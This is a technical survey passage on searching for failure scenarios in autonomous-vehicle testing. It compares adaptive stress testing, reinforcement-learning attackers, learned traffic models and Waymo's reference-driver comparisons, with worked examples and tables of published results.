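| Any earlier step | log p(a_t \| s_t) |

The reward uses logarithms of probabilities because reinforcement learning maximises a sum, and adding the logarithms gives the logarithm of the probabilities' product. In a hypothetical example, one collision takes three disturbances with probabilities of 0.5 each, and another takes two with probabilities of 0.9 and one with 0.01. The products are 0.125 and 0.0081, and the sums of logarithms are −2.1 and −4.8. Both collisions earn R_E, so the agent scores higher with the first.

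The miss distance serves the same purpose as the graded rewards described earlier. The size of R_E matters too. Suppose that ordinary walking misses the vehicle by 3 metres and has no likelihood penalty, while the most likely collision has a penalty of 20. If R_E is zero, ordinary walking scores −3 and the collision scores −20, so training produces an agent that never causes a collision. If R_E is 100, the collision scores 80.

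Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different moments are independent, which is convenient but doubtful for people. When a pedestrian makes a single decision to hurry, the model treats each step of her acceleration as a separate unlikely event. It therefore underestimates the probability of steady, purposeful behaviour.

### Tree search with random seeds

The agent often can't see the simulator's state, as with the ACAS X software, which came as a compiled program. Lee and colleagues therefore let the agent choose the seed of the random number generator instead of the disturbance itself. The simulator draws a disturbance from that seed and reports the disturbance's likelihood, whether a failure occurred and the miss distance. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the same state, so the list of seeds can represent the state.

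This works only if the driving system behaves identically on every replay. Full driving software that runs its parts in parallel may not do so, since repeated rollouts have produced different rewards.

The search itself is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. The tree's branches are sequences of seeds. Each rollout follows a branch that earlier rollouts have explored, adds one new seed at the end, and finishes with random seeds. The total reward then updates the average Q of every seed along the branch. To choose among known seeds at a branching point, the search takes the one with the highest value of

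Q + c · √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the branching point, n is the number of times the search has tried this seed there, and c sets how much it explores. Suppose c is 10, one seed has an average of −60 after 50 tries, and another has −65 after two. Their values are −57 and −51, so the search tries the second seed again in spite of its lower average.

There are too many seeds to try each one repeatedly, so the search limits the number of seeds at each branching point and raises that limit slowly as visits to the point increase. With a limit of 0.5 · √N, where N is the number of visits, a point can have at most five seeds after 100 visits and 50 after 10,000.

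### The pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to road vehicles and compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy. In the test scenario, a car approaches a crosswalk at 25 mph (11.17 metres per second) on an otherwise empty road. The car uses a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following the vehicle ahead. It treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead and ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the kerb.

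At every step, the searching agent sets six numbers per pedestrian. Two set her acceleration, and four set the errors in the car's measurement of her position and velocity. The agent can cause a collision through her movements, faulty sensing, or both. Over 100 steps, one pedestrian has 600 parameters, which is more than most of the gradient-free methods can handle well. The agent receives a reward of 0 for a collision. If a rollout ends without one, it receives −10,000 minus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

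The table lists the number of simulation steps and the total reward of the collision that each solver found. A reward closer to zero should mean a more likely collision. The starting distances are from the middle of the car's lane.

| Pedestrians | Tree search: steps | Reward | Reward without sensor errors | Deep RL: steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m away | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 800,000 | −62 |
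| One, 4 m away | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 800,000 | −1.7 |
| Two, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

Deep reinforcement learning found a more likely collision than tree search in each case. Tree search did worse partly because a random seed almost never produces a sensor error of exactly zero, and the small errors added up over the rollout. Setting these errors to zero closes most of the gap in the first case. In the third case, a single seed also determined the movements of both pedestrians, so the search couldn't change one pedestrian's movements without changing the other's.

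Deep reinforcement learning's speed advantage over tree search is less clear than the reported figures suggest. Koren and colleagues write that it needed less than 1% of the steps, but this is true only of the first and third cases. In the second, it needed 43%. They also multiplied tree search's average step count by 100 to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence in its results. A single run of tree search took about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million steps in the three cases. Compared with a single run, deep reinforcement learning was about 6 times faster in the first case and 16 times faster in the third, while tree search was 43 times faster in the second. The network also received the relative positions and velocities of the car and pedestrians, which tree search did not.

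There is also a problem with how the experiment scores likelihood. Instead of log p, the agent's reward uses −log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, roughly the number of standard deviations between a disturbance and the average one. Two later papers on the same crossing use −M. For a normal distribution, the true log-likelihood is −M²/2 plus a constant. These scores rank disturbances differently:

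| Score | One step at M = 4 | Four steps at M = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −M²/2 (log-likelihood) | −8 | −2 |
| −M | −4 | −4 |
| −log(1 + M) | −1.6 | −2.8 |

Under the pedestrian model, four gentle deviations are about 400 times as likely as one violent one. But the first paper's reward is higher for the violent one, so its search did not necessarily find the most likely collisions. The model is also crude, because its average pedestrian holds her course and ignores the car.

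Only the second case was useful to a developer. In that case, the pedestrian walked almost normally, and the car hit her because it had ignored her until she entered the road. The obvious fix is to make the car watch the kerb. In the other two cases, the pedestrian turned towards the car, and Koren and colleagues blamed her. Later versions of the reward account for blame and variety.

### One solver for many starting conditions

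The network in these experiments needed the simulator's state as input, and it learned to choose disturbances from only one starting position. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) removed both limits with a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step, its input is the starting condition and its own previous disturbance. Together with its memory of earlier disturbances, these determine what has happened so far, so the network doesn't need the state.

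The starting condition has five parameters: the pedestrian's position along and across the road, her speed, and the car's position and speed. Each training rollout draws them at random from continuous ranges, such as 26 to 44 metres for the car's distance. To compare the methods, the researchers split each range in half, giving 32 regions. They ran the older solvers separately at the centre of each region but used a single general network for all 32.

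| Solver | Collisions in 32 regions | Average reward | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 21 | −193 | −146 |
| 32 ordinary networks | 29 | −230 | −139 |
| 32 recurrent networks | 30 | −236 | −126 |
| One general network, same centre points | 25 | −148 | −99 |
| One general network, any point in each region | 32 | −134 | −92 |

The result of 32 out of 32 comes from an easier test, in which the general network could try many starting points in each region and keep the best. At the same centre points, it missed seven collisions, while the specialised recurrent networks missed two. It did find a likelier worst case and had a better average, though the average may partly reflect the seven misses if those were the hardest regions. A tester might therefore use the general network to find promising starting conditions and run a separate search at points where it finds nothing.

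The general network converged after about 100 rounds of training, while the separate networks were still improving after 500. Dividing each range into three parts instead of two would have required 243 separate networks, and dividing it into ten would have required 100,000, so sharing one network helps more as the ranges are divided more finely. Even so, 100 rounds took many rollouts, either 100,000 or a million, depending on which of the paper's two inconsistent figures for the size of a round is used.

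### Searching without a distance term

Some failures, such as a planner freezing at a junction, have no obvious miss distance. The reward then does nothing to guide the searching agent towards its first failure. The likelihood term even leads the agent away from failures if the driving system is reasonably good, because it rewards ordinary behaviour.

*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) adapts Go-Explore to this problem. The algorithm had set records on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a player must complete long sequences of actions before scoring. Go-Explore keeps an archive of intermediate points, called cells. It picks a cell, favouring those with a high estimated value and few visits, replays the disturbances that led there, and explores at random from there, so it doesn't have to rediscover the early part of a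 difficult sequence every time.

The researchers tried three versions of the crosswalk, with 100 rounds for each solver:

| Version | Pedestrian's start | Steps | Distance term | Solvers that found a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 m away | 50 of 0.1 s | Yes | All three |
| Medium | 6 m away | 50 of 0.1 s | No | Tree search, Go-Explore |
| Hard | 6 m away | 100 of 0.05 s | No | Go-Explore |

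Deep reinforcement learning found the best collisions in the easy version and none in the others. The missing distance term is the likely reason, but the pedestrian also started farther away, so the experiment doesn't isolate it. The medium and hard versions use the same street and both last five seconds. They differ only in that the agent makes twice as many decisions in the hard version, and with that change tree search failed within this budget. A tester who lets the agent change a pedestrian's acceleration every half second, rather than 20 times a second, may well find failures that a finer search misses.

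After Go-Explore has found a failure, a second phase looks for a more likely version of it. A network starts training at the last step of the known failure, where a collision is easy to cause. The starting point then moves back one step at a time until the network controls the whole rollout. This phase improved the collisions found by every solver, but it used batches ten times as large as those in the original searches, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

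### Editing the scenario or driving in it

A policy can change a scenario before the rollout or control a road user during it. Zoox's patent on lowering the reward covers both.

In *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to edit recorded traffic. At each step, the policy can add a vehicle, alter a vehicle's path, replace the path with a newly sampled one, block a patch of road, or stop editing. The number of parameters can therefore grow during the search, unlike in an ordinary search over a fixed list of parameters.

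The policy's final reward depends on how many safe driving plans the vehicle has left. The researchers define a set of possible plans, such as going straight or changing lanes to the left or right, and check each for collisions. If a car in front brakes, going straight may become unsafe while both lane changes remain possible. Adding a car on the left removes another plan, even if that car never comes closer than the one in front and so doesn't change the minimum distance. The reward rises as safe plans disappear but includes a penalty if none is left, because no driver could then avoid the crash. During editing, a model trained on real traffic also penalises unlikely changes.

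The table compares the method with three others, averaged over two planners. STRIVE searches the compressed representation of a learned traffic model.

| Method | Collision rate | Traffic rule violations |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| AdvSim | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| STRIVE | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Editing policy | 7.8% | 1.6% |

Much of the improvement comes from adding vehicles. A basic version that could only alter existing paths reached a collision rate of 3.2%. Adding vehicles raised this to 5.6%, resampling paths to 7.1%, and counting safe plans to 7.8%. AdvSim's collision rate was 3.7% here but 32.8% in its own experiments, so these rates depend heavily on the planners, the recorded scenes and the simulator. They are useful only for comparing methods within one experiment.

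As the paper describes it, a reward based on counting safe plans doesn't depend on the driving system under test, so the policy should remain usable after a software update. But for the same reason, training can't teach the policy a particular driving system's weaknesses, such as always braking too late for white vans.

The road users in an edited scenario follow preset paths. A policy that drives a car during the rollout can wait until the driving system commits to a lane change and then speed up. Engineers need to save the policy as well as the car's movements, because the driving system may change lanes a second later after the next software update, and recorded movements can't adjust to that.

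ReMAV reduces the search in a different way, by learning from recordings of the driving system before attacking it. It fits a reward model, a network that scores the recorded behaviour, and uses the scores to find situations where the system's behaviour seems uncertain. The search then concentrates its disturbances there. If the behaviour seems uncertain in only three seconds of a 20-second rollout, a search that sets two numbers at each of ten steps per second has 60 parameters instead of 400. This method can miss errors that the driving system makes consistently. If the system never slows down for cyclists at a certain kind of junction, its recorded behaviour there is regular, and the reward model may not mark it as uncertain.

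### Dynasto: learned actions, then starting conditions

Policies trained to cause collisions tend to learn crude attacks, such as cutting in so closely that nobody could brake in time. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) rewards only collisions in which the attacking car left the driving system enough room to react. It also searches over starting conditions, which a policy trained from a narrow range of positions and speeds would hardly explore.

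Their simulator, HighwayEnv, shows traffic from above in two dimensions. The driving system shares a two-lane highway with one attacking car, which can change lanes in either direction, speed up, slow down or carry on. After a collision, software checks the recording against temporal-logic rules. It rejects the collision as invalid if the attacker did any of the following:

- cut in at less than the safe distance;
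- braked in front of the driving system at less than the safe distance;
- accelerated from behind into the driving system's lane position and hit it.

For a vehicle travelling at speed v behind another at speed u, with both able to brake at 5 m/s², the safe distance is

d_safe = (v² − u²) / 10 + 0.2v + 5

The first term is the difference in braking distance, the second is the distance driven during a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, and the last is a margin of 5 metres. At 25 metres per second behind a car travelling at 20, the formula gives 32.5 metres. If both travel at 25, it gives only 10 metres, a headway of 0.4 seconds. A reaction time of half a second would raise this to 17.5 metres, so some collisions that count as valid here would be very hard for a slower system to avoid, let alone a human driver.

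The attacker earns 30 points for a valid collision. For an invalid one, it loses 0.2 points for every metre by which the distance was too short. It also earns up to one point per step for staying inside the safe distance, which guides training before the first collision.

Training the attacker takes three-quarters of the 4,000 test runs allowed. A genetic algorithm uses the rest to replay the attacks that worked with different starting lanes, positions, headings and speeds. The driving system still reacts during these replays, but the attacker no longer does.

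Humeniuk and colleagues tested two driving systems, both small networks, and repeated each experiment at least ten times. Dynasto found 60 to 70% more valid failures than the learned attacker alone. A genetic algorithm that evolved fixed lists of actions that could not react beat an earlier learned attacker rewarded for every collision, valid or not. Defining the failure properly evidently mattered more than learning to react. When the learned attacker also had the stricter reward, it beat the genetic algorithm.

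The roughly 200 distinct failures per driving system fell into about 12 patterns. In some, the driving system didn't brake for a slowing car. In others, it changed lanes into a car beside it, or pulled in so closely ahead of another car that the other car hit it. These are obvious faults, and both driving systems had only 8,000 steps of training, so it is unclear how the method would perform on a system without such faults. It is also unclear how it would perform in traffic with more than one other car.

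### Language models as proposers

All the methods described so far need someone to decide what the searching agent may change. A language model can itself suggest the kind of threat, because its training text describes pedestrians stepping out from behind trucks and drivers running red lights. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents one such method, SCENGE.

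SCENGE starts with a description of a harmless scene, such as a car driving across a corner. It retrieves relevant entries from 27 traffic regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 common types of pre-crash situation. A language model uses these to describe the type, position and behaviour of one dangerous road user, the kind of road and the state of the traffic lights. This description fills in a template in Scenic, a programming language for scenarios, and the CARLA simulator runs the result.

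A second stage adds ten background vehicles and picks the four that most influence the autonomous vehicle and the dangerous road user. It then uses gradients to adjust part of these four vehicles' paths so that they stay close to the autonomous vehicle and block its view without moving too abruptly. In one result, a pedestrian appears from behind an obstruction while a car in the next lane prevents the autonomous vehicle from swerving.

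The comparison uses SafeBench, a 2022 test platform that evaluates competing generators with the same driving systems and scoring. It covers eight basic situations, such as an unprotected left turn, with ten routes for each. Each generator produced 800 scenarios, ten per route, to test three driving systems trained by reinforcement learning. SCENGE's scenarios caused collisions in 82.0% of cases. The rate was 75.1% for ChatScene, an earlier generator that also uses a language model, and between 40% and 49% for AdvSim and three other older methods.

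Liu and colleagues report an improvement of 31.96%, which is the lead in percentage points over the average of the five other generators. The lead over ChatScene is 6.9 points, and ChatScene did slightly better in two of the eight situations. The choice of language model made little difference (81.3% with GPT-4o and 82.0% with QwQ-32B). Altering six background vehicles gave 78.1%, less than the 80.3% from altering two.

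As the paper describes it, neither stage of SCENGE uses the driving system's reward to decide what to try next, so it is not a complete search in the sense of the basic loop. The language model proposes threats that would be hard for drivers in general, and the second stage works on paths recorded beforehand. The obvious extension would be to give the language model each rollout's reward and ask for a revised scenario, though this would add a model call to every round.

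The driving systems in SafeBench also seem fairly easy to break, since even the weakest generator caused collisions in 40% of scenarios. SCENGE had a much smaller effect on LMDrive, an autopilot that combines language with camera and lidar data. LMDrive's driving score fell from 87.7 on harmless routes to 83.7 with the dangerous road user and 80.4 with the altered traffic, and the last drop is within the reported spread of about five points. SafeBench let researchers compare generators directly, and ChatScene and SCENGE kept its situations and types of driving system. Later tests such as CCTest add modern end-to-end autopilots and require that a safe response exists.

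### Where learned search breaks down

A learned search can keep returning the same failure. In adaptive stress testing, every failure earns the same R_E, so once the agent has found one, it can raise its reward further only by finding a more likely one. If one collision has a likelihood penalty of 20 and an entirely different one has a penalty of 21, the best policy causes the first every time, even though a developer would want to see both. Training several agents from different random starting weights may produce different failures, but the reward doesn't require the failures to differ.

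Training is also unreliable. Koren and colleagues found that results varied too much with fewer than 4,000 steps per update. Humeniuk and colleagues tried three reinforcement learning algorithms and kept the one that worked best. They also tried improving the attacker and the starting conditions together. This sometimes produced more failures but was less stable, because each part had to adapt to changes in the other. For one of the two driving systems, it was no better on average than the attacker alone.

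This instability makes a negative result hard to interpret. In the medium crosswalk, deep reinforcement learning found no failure, although tree search showed that failures existed. If a learned search returns nothing, the driving system may be safe, or the training may have gone wrong. Useful checks include running the search on a driving system with a known fault and comparing it with random sampling or a genetic algorithm given the same budget.

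Changes to the driving system are the problem that takes the most computing time to handle. An attacker that has learned to exploit late braking loses much of its value when engineers fix the timing, and the new version may have weaknesses that the attacker never encountered in training. At AV-Fuzzer's pace of 3.6 minutes per rollout, repeating 100,000 training rollouts for each release would take 250 days on one machine, or two and a half days on 100 machines. Continuing from the old attacker's weights should shorten the training, but it also starts the search near the old failures.

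Lee and colleagues proposed a variant for this situation, differential adaptive stress testing, which runs the old and new versions in parallel and rewards the agent when the new one fails and the old one doesn't. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the collision avoidance system it was to replace. The method still requires a new search, and each step now needs two simulations, but it directs the search towards faults that the update introduced.

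## Keeping the scenarios plausible, avoidable and different from each other

The standard objection to searching for low rewards is that a search finds whatever lowers the reward most easily. It may move a car as no real car could move, cause a crash that no driver could avoid, or find the same crash many times. The last two problems appear together in an experiment in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019). Two cars approach a crosswalk, one behind the other, and a pedestrian sets out from each side. Ordinary adaptive stress testing returned 25 failures, the full number requested. In the typical failure, the front car stopped well short of the crosswalk, and a pedestrian then moved too close to it. The researchers attributed all 25 failures to the pedestrians, so an engineer would have learned almost nothing about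 the cars.

### Hard limits on motion

The simplest way to prevent impossible motion is to cap each parameter, but caps on single moments can still allow it because small changes add up. *CaDRE* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) starts from recorded traffic and alters one car's acceleration by up to 2 m/s² and its steering angle by up to 22.5 degrees at every step. An extra 2 m/s² throughout a 15-second scenario adds 30 metres per second to the car's speed. A steering angle of 22.5 degrees puts a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase on a circle with a radius of 6.8 metres. At 15 metres per second, that turn requires a sideways acceleration of 3.4 g, several times what road tyres can provide. CaDRE's caps still allow it, because the method moves cars with the kinematic bicycle model, in which tyres never slip. CaDRE also doesn't account for lanes or barriers, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

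A tester can close these gaps by checking the whole path before running the driving system. Checking top speed, sideways acceleration and the edges of the road takes little computing. But limits can't rank the scenarios that pass. If pedestrians are capped at 3 metres per second, one running at 2.9 is as acceptable as one strolling at 1.3.

### A price on improbable scenarios

A likelihood term does rank them. Instead of R(x) alone, the search minimises

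R(x) − λ log p(x)

where λ sets how much the scenario likelihood p(x) matters. Since log p(x) is negative for small probabilities, the second term adds a penalty that grows as the scenario becomes less likely.

In the earlier examples, one pedestrian sprints across a motorway (a likelihood of one in a billion) and another walks briskly across a wet street (one in 100,000). Suppose the vehicle hits the first at 20 metres per second and the second at 12, and the reward in a collision is the negative of the impact speed. In a third scenario, with a likelihood of one in ten, a pedestrian crosses normally and the vehicle stops 3 metres short, for a reward of 3. The search selects the scenario with the lowest score in each column.

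| Scenario | −log p | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway sprinter | 20.7 | −20 | 0.7 | 21.4 |
| Wet street | 11.5 | −12 | −0.5 | 11.0 |
| Normal crossing | 2.3 | 3 | 5.3 | 7.6 |

The search returns the wet street only if λ lies between about 0.87 and 1.63. Below that range it returns the sprinter, and above that range it returns a crossing in which nothing goes wrong. Adaptive stress testing avoids the second outcome by giving every failure a large constant bonus.

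A value of λ that works well in one simulator may not work in another. For example, if the likelihood is a product over time steps, halving the step length doubles the number of factors and can roughly double the penalty. Finding a trustworthy p(x) is harder than choosing λ, since hand-written models can be as crude as the pedestrian model in the crosswalk experiments.

### STRIVE

A learned traffic model gets its probabilities from recordings. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2022) presents STRIVE, a method that searches inside such a model. The model is a conditional variational autoencoder, in which one neural network compresses each vehicle's future motion into a short list of numbers, z, and another, the decoder, turns z back into a path. A third network takes the map and the last two seconds of traffic and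 outputs a normal distribution over z, which measures how likely each future is. The decoder produces accelerations and feeds them through the kinematic bicycle model, so even an improbable z can't make a car slide sideways or jump.

STRIVE starts from eight seconds of recorded traffic, keeps the first two fixed and changes the other six. The planner under test is a black box, yet STRIVE uses gradients, because it keeps a differentiable imitation of the planner inside the traffic model. Each step of the search goes as follows:

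1. The decoder turns the current lists z into paths for all vehicles, including an estimated path for the tested one.
2. The real planner drives through this traffic.
3. STRIVE adjusts the tested vehicle's z so that the estimated path moves closer to the real one.
4. It then adjusts everyone else's z by gradient, to bring one of them into the estimated path while the traffic as a whole stays likely, stays close to the recording and avoids other collisions.

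STRIVE gives each vehicle a weight that falls exponentially with its distance from the tested one, instead of choosing the attacker in advance. If three cars are 2, 5 and 10 metres away, they get 95%, 5% and almost 0% of the weight. The likelihood term, which keeps a car close to ordinary driving, is multiplied by one minus the car's weight, so it applies at 5% strength to the nearest car and at 95% or more to the others. In effect, each car has its own λ, and the attacker's is close to zero. Rempe and colleagues did this because their recordings contain no collisions, and a large likelihood term would make it very hard to get a car to cause one.

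The researchers took 1,200 sequences from nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, and kept those that looked most likely to produce a useful collision, fewer than 500 in all. They tested STRIVE against two planners, one that replayed the recorded path and a rule-based one that reacted to traffic five times a second and couldn't change lanes. STRIVE caused collisions in 43.7% of scenes with the replay planner. With the rule-based planner, it raised the collision rate from 1.2% in the unaltered scenes to 27.4%.

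To see what the traffic model contributed, the researchers also attacked the replayed planner with a method similar to AdvSim, which adjusts one chosen car's acceleration without a traffic model. The table covers scenes where both methods caused a collision.

| Measure | No traffic model | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Attacker hits a non-drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
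| Distance from the most similar recorded drive | 0.97 m | 0.72 m |
| Crashes with a known escape path | 73.4% | 83.5% |

STRIVE's attackers also scored as far more likely under its own traffic model, but that comparison favours STRIVE because it optimises this likelihood. The lower acceleration is better evidence that the attackers are plausible. Even so, about one attacker in nine ran into a part of the map where cars can't drive.

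### Adv-BMT and Waabi's flow model

STRIVE has to push a car towards a collision that is almost impossible under its traffic model. *Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by starting with the collision. It places an attacking car in contact with the tested vehicle at a random time and angle. A transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) then predicts the attacker's motion backwards, step by step, to the start of the scenario. The same network can predict forwards, and it needs no recorded collisions for training.

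Simple rules remove bad results, such as scenarios in which the attacker barely moves and waits for its victim. One rule caps the path's curvature at 0.8. If the unit is radians per metre, this permits a turning radius of 1.25 metres, much tighter than any ordinary car can manage, so the rule removes only the most extreme paths.

Liu and colleagues compared Adv-BMT with three earlier methods on 500 recorded scenes. For this test, Adv-BMT had to take over an existing car, as the others do. The last two columns give the Jensen–Shannon divergence between generated and real traffic, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ.

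| Method | Hits the tested vehicle | Hits other traffic | Difference in speed | Difference in acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 47.0% | 27.1% | 0.137 | 0.480 |
| SEAL | 58.2% | 26.1% | 0.239 | 0.561 |
| STRIVE | 53.4% | 35.8% | 0.117 | 0.432 |
| Adv-BMT | 100% | 39.1% | 0.142 | 0.435 |
| Adv-BMT with reacting traffic | 99.7% | 37.3% | 0.188 | 0.534 |

The 100% follows largely from the design. The tested vehicle keeps to its recorded path, so a method that starts from a collision on that path will almost always produce one. A driving system that reacts might well avoid many of these crashes. STRIVE scores slightly better on realism in both columns, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between variety and realistic motion. In nearly two-fifths of cases, the attacker also hits a bystander. When the network lets the surrounding traffic react to the attacker, that share falls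 a little, but the motion resembles the recordings less.

Researchers at Waabi, a self-driving truck company, object to the emphasis on collisions. Real drivers aren't trying to crash, according to Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, and adversarial methods neglect the near misses that make up much of real danger. Their generator learns what dangerous traffic looks like from examples. It also compresses motion into lists z, and a second network learns a velocity v(z, t) that carries an ordinary z to a dangerous one along

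dz/dt = v(z, t), from t = 0 to t = 1

Stopping at t = 0.5 gives a moderately dangerous scene, because the decoder can turn any point along the way into a plausible future.

Waabi had only about 500 real dangerous scenes, so the researchers added some 10,000 simulated ones in which a scripted car cuts in or brakes hard. They counted a near miss when time to collision fell below three seconds. Training the second network only on real dangerous scenes gave near misses in 35% of cases, and training it only on simulated ones gave 40%. Mixtures with 40 or 60% real data reached 58%. The main comparison used held-out real scenes and somewhat different settings.

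| Method | Near misses | Road users in a collision | Difference in speed | Difference in acceleration | Difference in jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain traffic model | 22.9% | 0.7% | 0.245 | 0.101 | 0.017 |
| Trained on dangerous scenes only | 31.2% | 0.8% | 0.278 | 0.136 | 0.019 |
| STRIVE | 30.2% | 7.0% | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.013 |
| Waabi's flow model | 45.8% | 1.6% | 0.262 | 0.131 | 0.021 |

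Waabi's model produced 50% more near misses than STRIVE and was closer to real traffic in speed and acceleration, though STRIVE was closer in jerk. The test set contains only about 100 scenes, so the size of the lead is uncertain. Collisions count against STRIVE in this comparison, although it is designed to cause them.

The two sets of realism figures aren't comparable (STRIVE's difference in acceleration is 0.432 in one and 0.151 in the other). Both compare speeds and accelerations across many scenes, so they don't flag a driver who crosses three lanes for no reason, as long as he does it smoothly.

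Waabi's generator doesn't use the driving system, so it finds scenes that are dangerous in general rather than ones that expose a particular system's weaknesses. To find those weaknesses, CMA-ES or Bayesian optimisation could choose z and score each rollout with the driving system's reward. The decoder would keep the motion reasonable, but it wouldn't help with ice, since Gong and colleagues list vehicle models with friction as future work.

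### Looking for an escape path

A plausible crash may still be unavoidable, as when a car at a red light is hit from behind. STRIVE tests for this with a second optimisation, which keeps the other vehicles on their dangerous paths and searches for a likely path on which the tested vehicle avoids the collision. If it finds none, it discards the scenario. It found such a path in 82.4% of crashes with the replayed planner and 86.8% with the rule-based one. Crashes from behind were the least likely to have one.

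The test can go wrong in both directions. A failed optimisation doesn't prove that no escape exists, and a successful one may rely on information about what everyone is about to do, which a driver doesn't have. Suppose a child runs out from behind a van when a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 12 metres away. Stopping at 7 m/s² takes 16 metres, so no driver who first reacts when the child appears can stop in time. The optimiser can still find an escape by braking two seconds earlier. Geometry alone can't determine whether a good driver would have slowed beside the van anyway.

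### Rules of blame

Corso and colleagues asked instead whether the vehicle had behaved properly. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules designed so that no collisions occur if everyone follows them. For a vehicle at speed v₁ behind another at speed v₂, the minimum safe distance is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v₂² / (2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the response time, a is the most the follower might accelerate during that time, b_min is the braking expected of the follower and b_max is the hardest braking by the vehicle ahead. Similar formulas cover oncoming and sideways motion. When the situation becomes dangerous both lengthways and sideways, each party has to respond in a prescribed way, usually by braking at a minimum rate. Any step at which the vehicle doesn't do so is improper.

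The modified search counts a collision as a failure only if the share of improper steps exceeds a threshold. For rollouts without a failure, the printed reward subtracts this share, which would steer the search away from improper driving, so the sign is presumably a misprint. The researchers tested the modified search with one pedestrian and sampled 1,000 sequences from each trained attacker. With the original reward, the car was blameless in most collisions. In one, it slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side. With the new reward, every collision involved some improper driving, and in most the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the rollout. In a typical case, the car failed to stop for a pedestrian because of errors in its sensor readings.

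Whether a car's driving counts as proper depends on the values used in the safe-distance formula. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero, because their simulated car reacts instantly, and both braking rates to 0.7 g. For two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, this gives a safe distance of zero, so driving bumper to bumper counts as proper. With a response time of one second and their acceleration limit of 0.1 g, the safe distance would be 23 metres. They warn that industrial users should choose these values carefully.

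A crash can also be avoidable even when the vehicle is not to blame. If another driver runs a red light, the vehicle that hits him may have broken no rule, but an attentive person might have seen him coming and braked. A filter based on blame would discard this case, even though a passenger would very much want the vehicle to handle it.

### Comparison with a reference driver

A more direct test is to put a model of a competent human in the same scenario. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes comparing Waymo's system with a simulated reference agent whose response times and braking are based on recorded human driving. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) uses a model called NIEON, which represents a non-impaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Waymo points out that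 no such person exists, since everybody looks away sometimes, so the standard is higher than average human driving.

Waymo takes its scenarios from crash databases, dashcam recordings, its own driving and expert knowledge. Staff often stage one on a test track, record it and then change the positions or speeds of the other road users in simulation until the scenario requires urgent evasive action. This resembles the search loop, with crash data as the starting point. In a summary of its own tests, Waymo says that its system does at least as well as NIEON, both for collisions in general and for those that could cause serious injury.

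The comparison also makes some unavoidable crashes useful. If the reference driver hits the obstacle at 5 metres per second and the driving system hits it at 12, the system has a fault even though neither could stop in time. A filter that keeps only avoidable failures would discard this case. When the comparison starts also matters. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), which applies NIEON to reconstructed fatal collisions, distinguishes staying out of a conflict, as a driver does by slowing beside the parked van, from responding well once in one.

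NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor, ReD (short for Reference Driver), that also chooses between braking and swerving and can slow down before a conflict develops. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Communications*, describes the model. The work is a collaboration between Waymo and Delft University of Technology and builds on active inference, a neuroscience theory that people act to keep surprise low.

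The simulated driver doesn't receive other cars' exact speeds. It sees how large a car looks and how fast that size grows. For a car of width w at distance d, closing at speed Δv, the angular size grows at about

wΔv / d²

so the same closing speed is four times harder to notice at twice the distance. Below a threshold, the model notices nothing. It then imagines many possible paths for the other car and assumes at first that the other driver will obey the rules of the road. Surprise builds up as events depart from its plan, and only when the total crosses a threshold does it look for a new plan. It finds one with the cross-entropy method, using a deliberately small number of candidates because people under pressure don't consider many options.

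In one run, the car ahead braked sharply. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 to move its foot, for a response time of 1.4 seconds. The researchers tuned the parameters by hand on two kinds of conflict and kept the same values for a third.

One of the conflicts shows how hard it is to tell whether a crash is avoidable. An oncoming car drifts into the driver's lane at a medium angle, heading straight for him. Most people in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. The drivers couldn't tell whether the other car would continue or turn back. With ten times as many candidate plans, the model crashed in 51.6% of runs.

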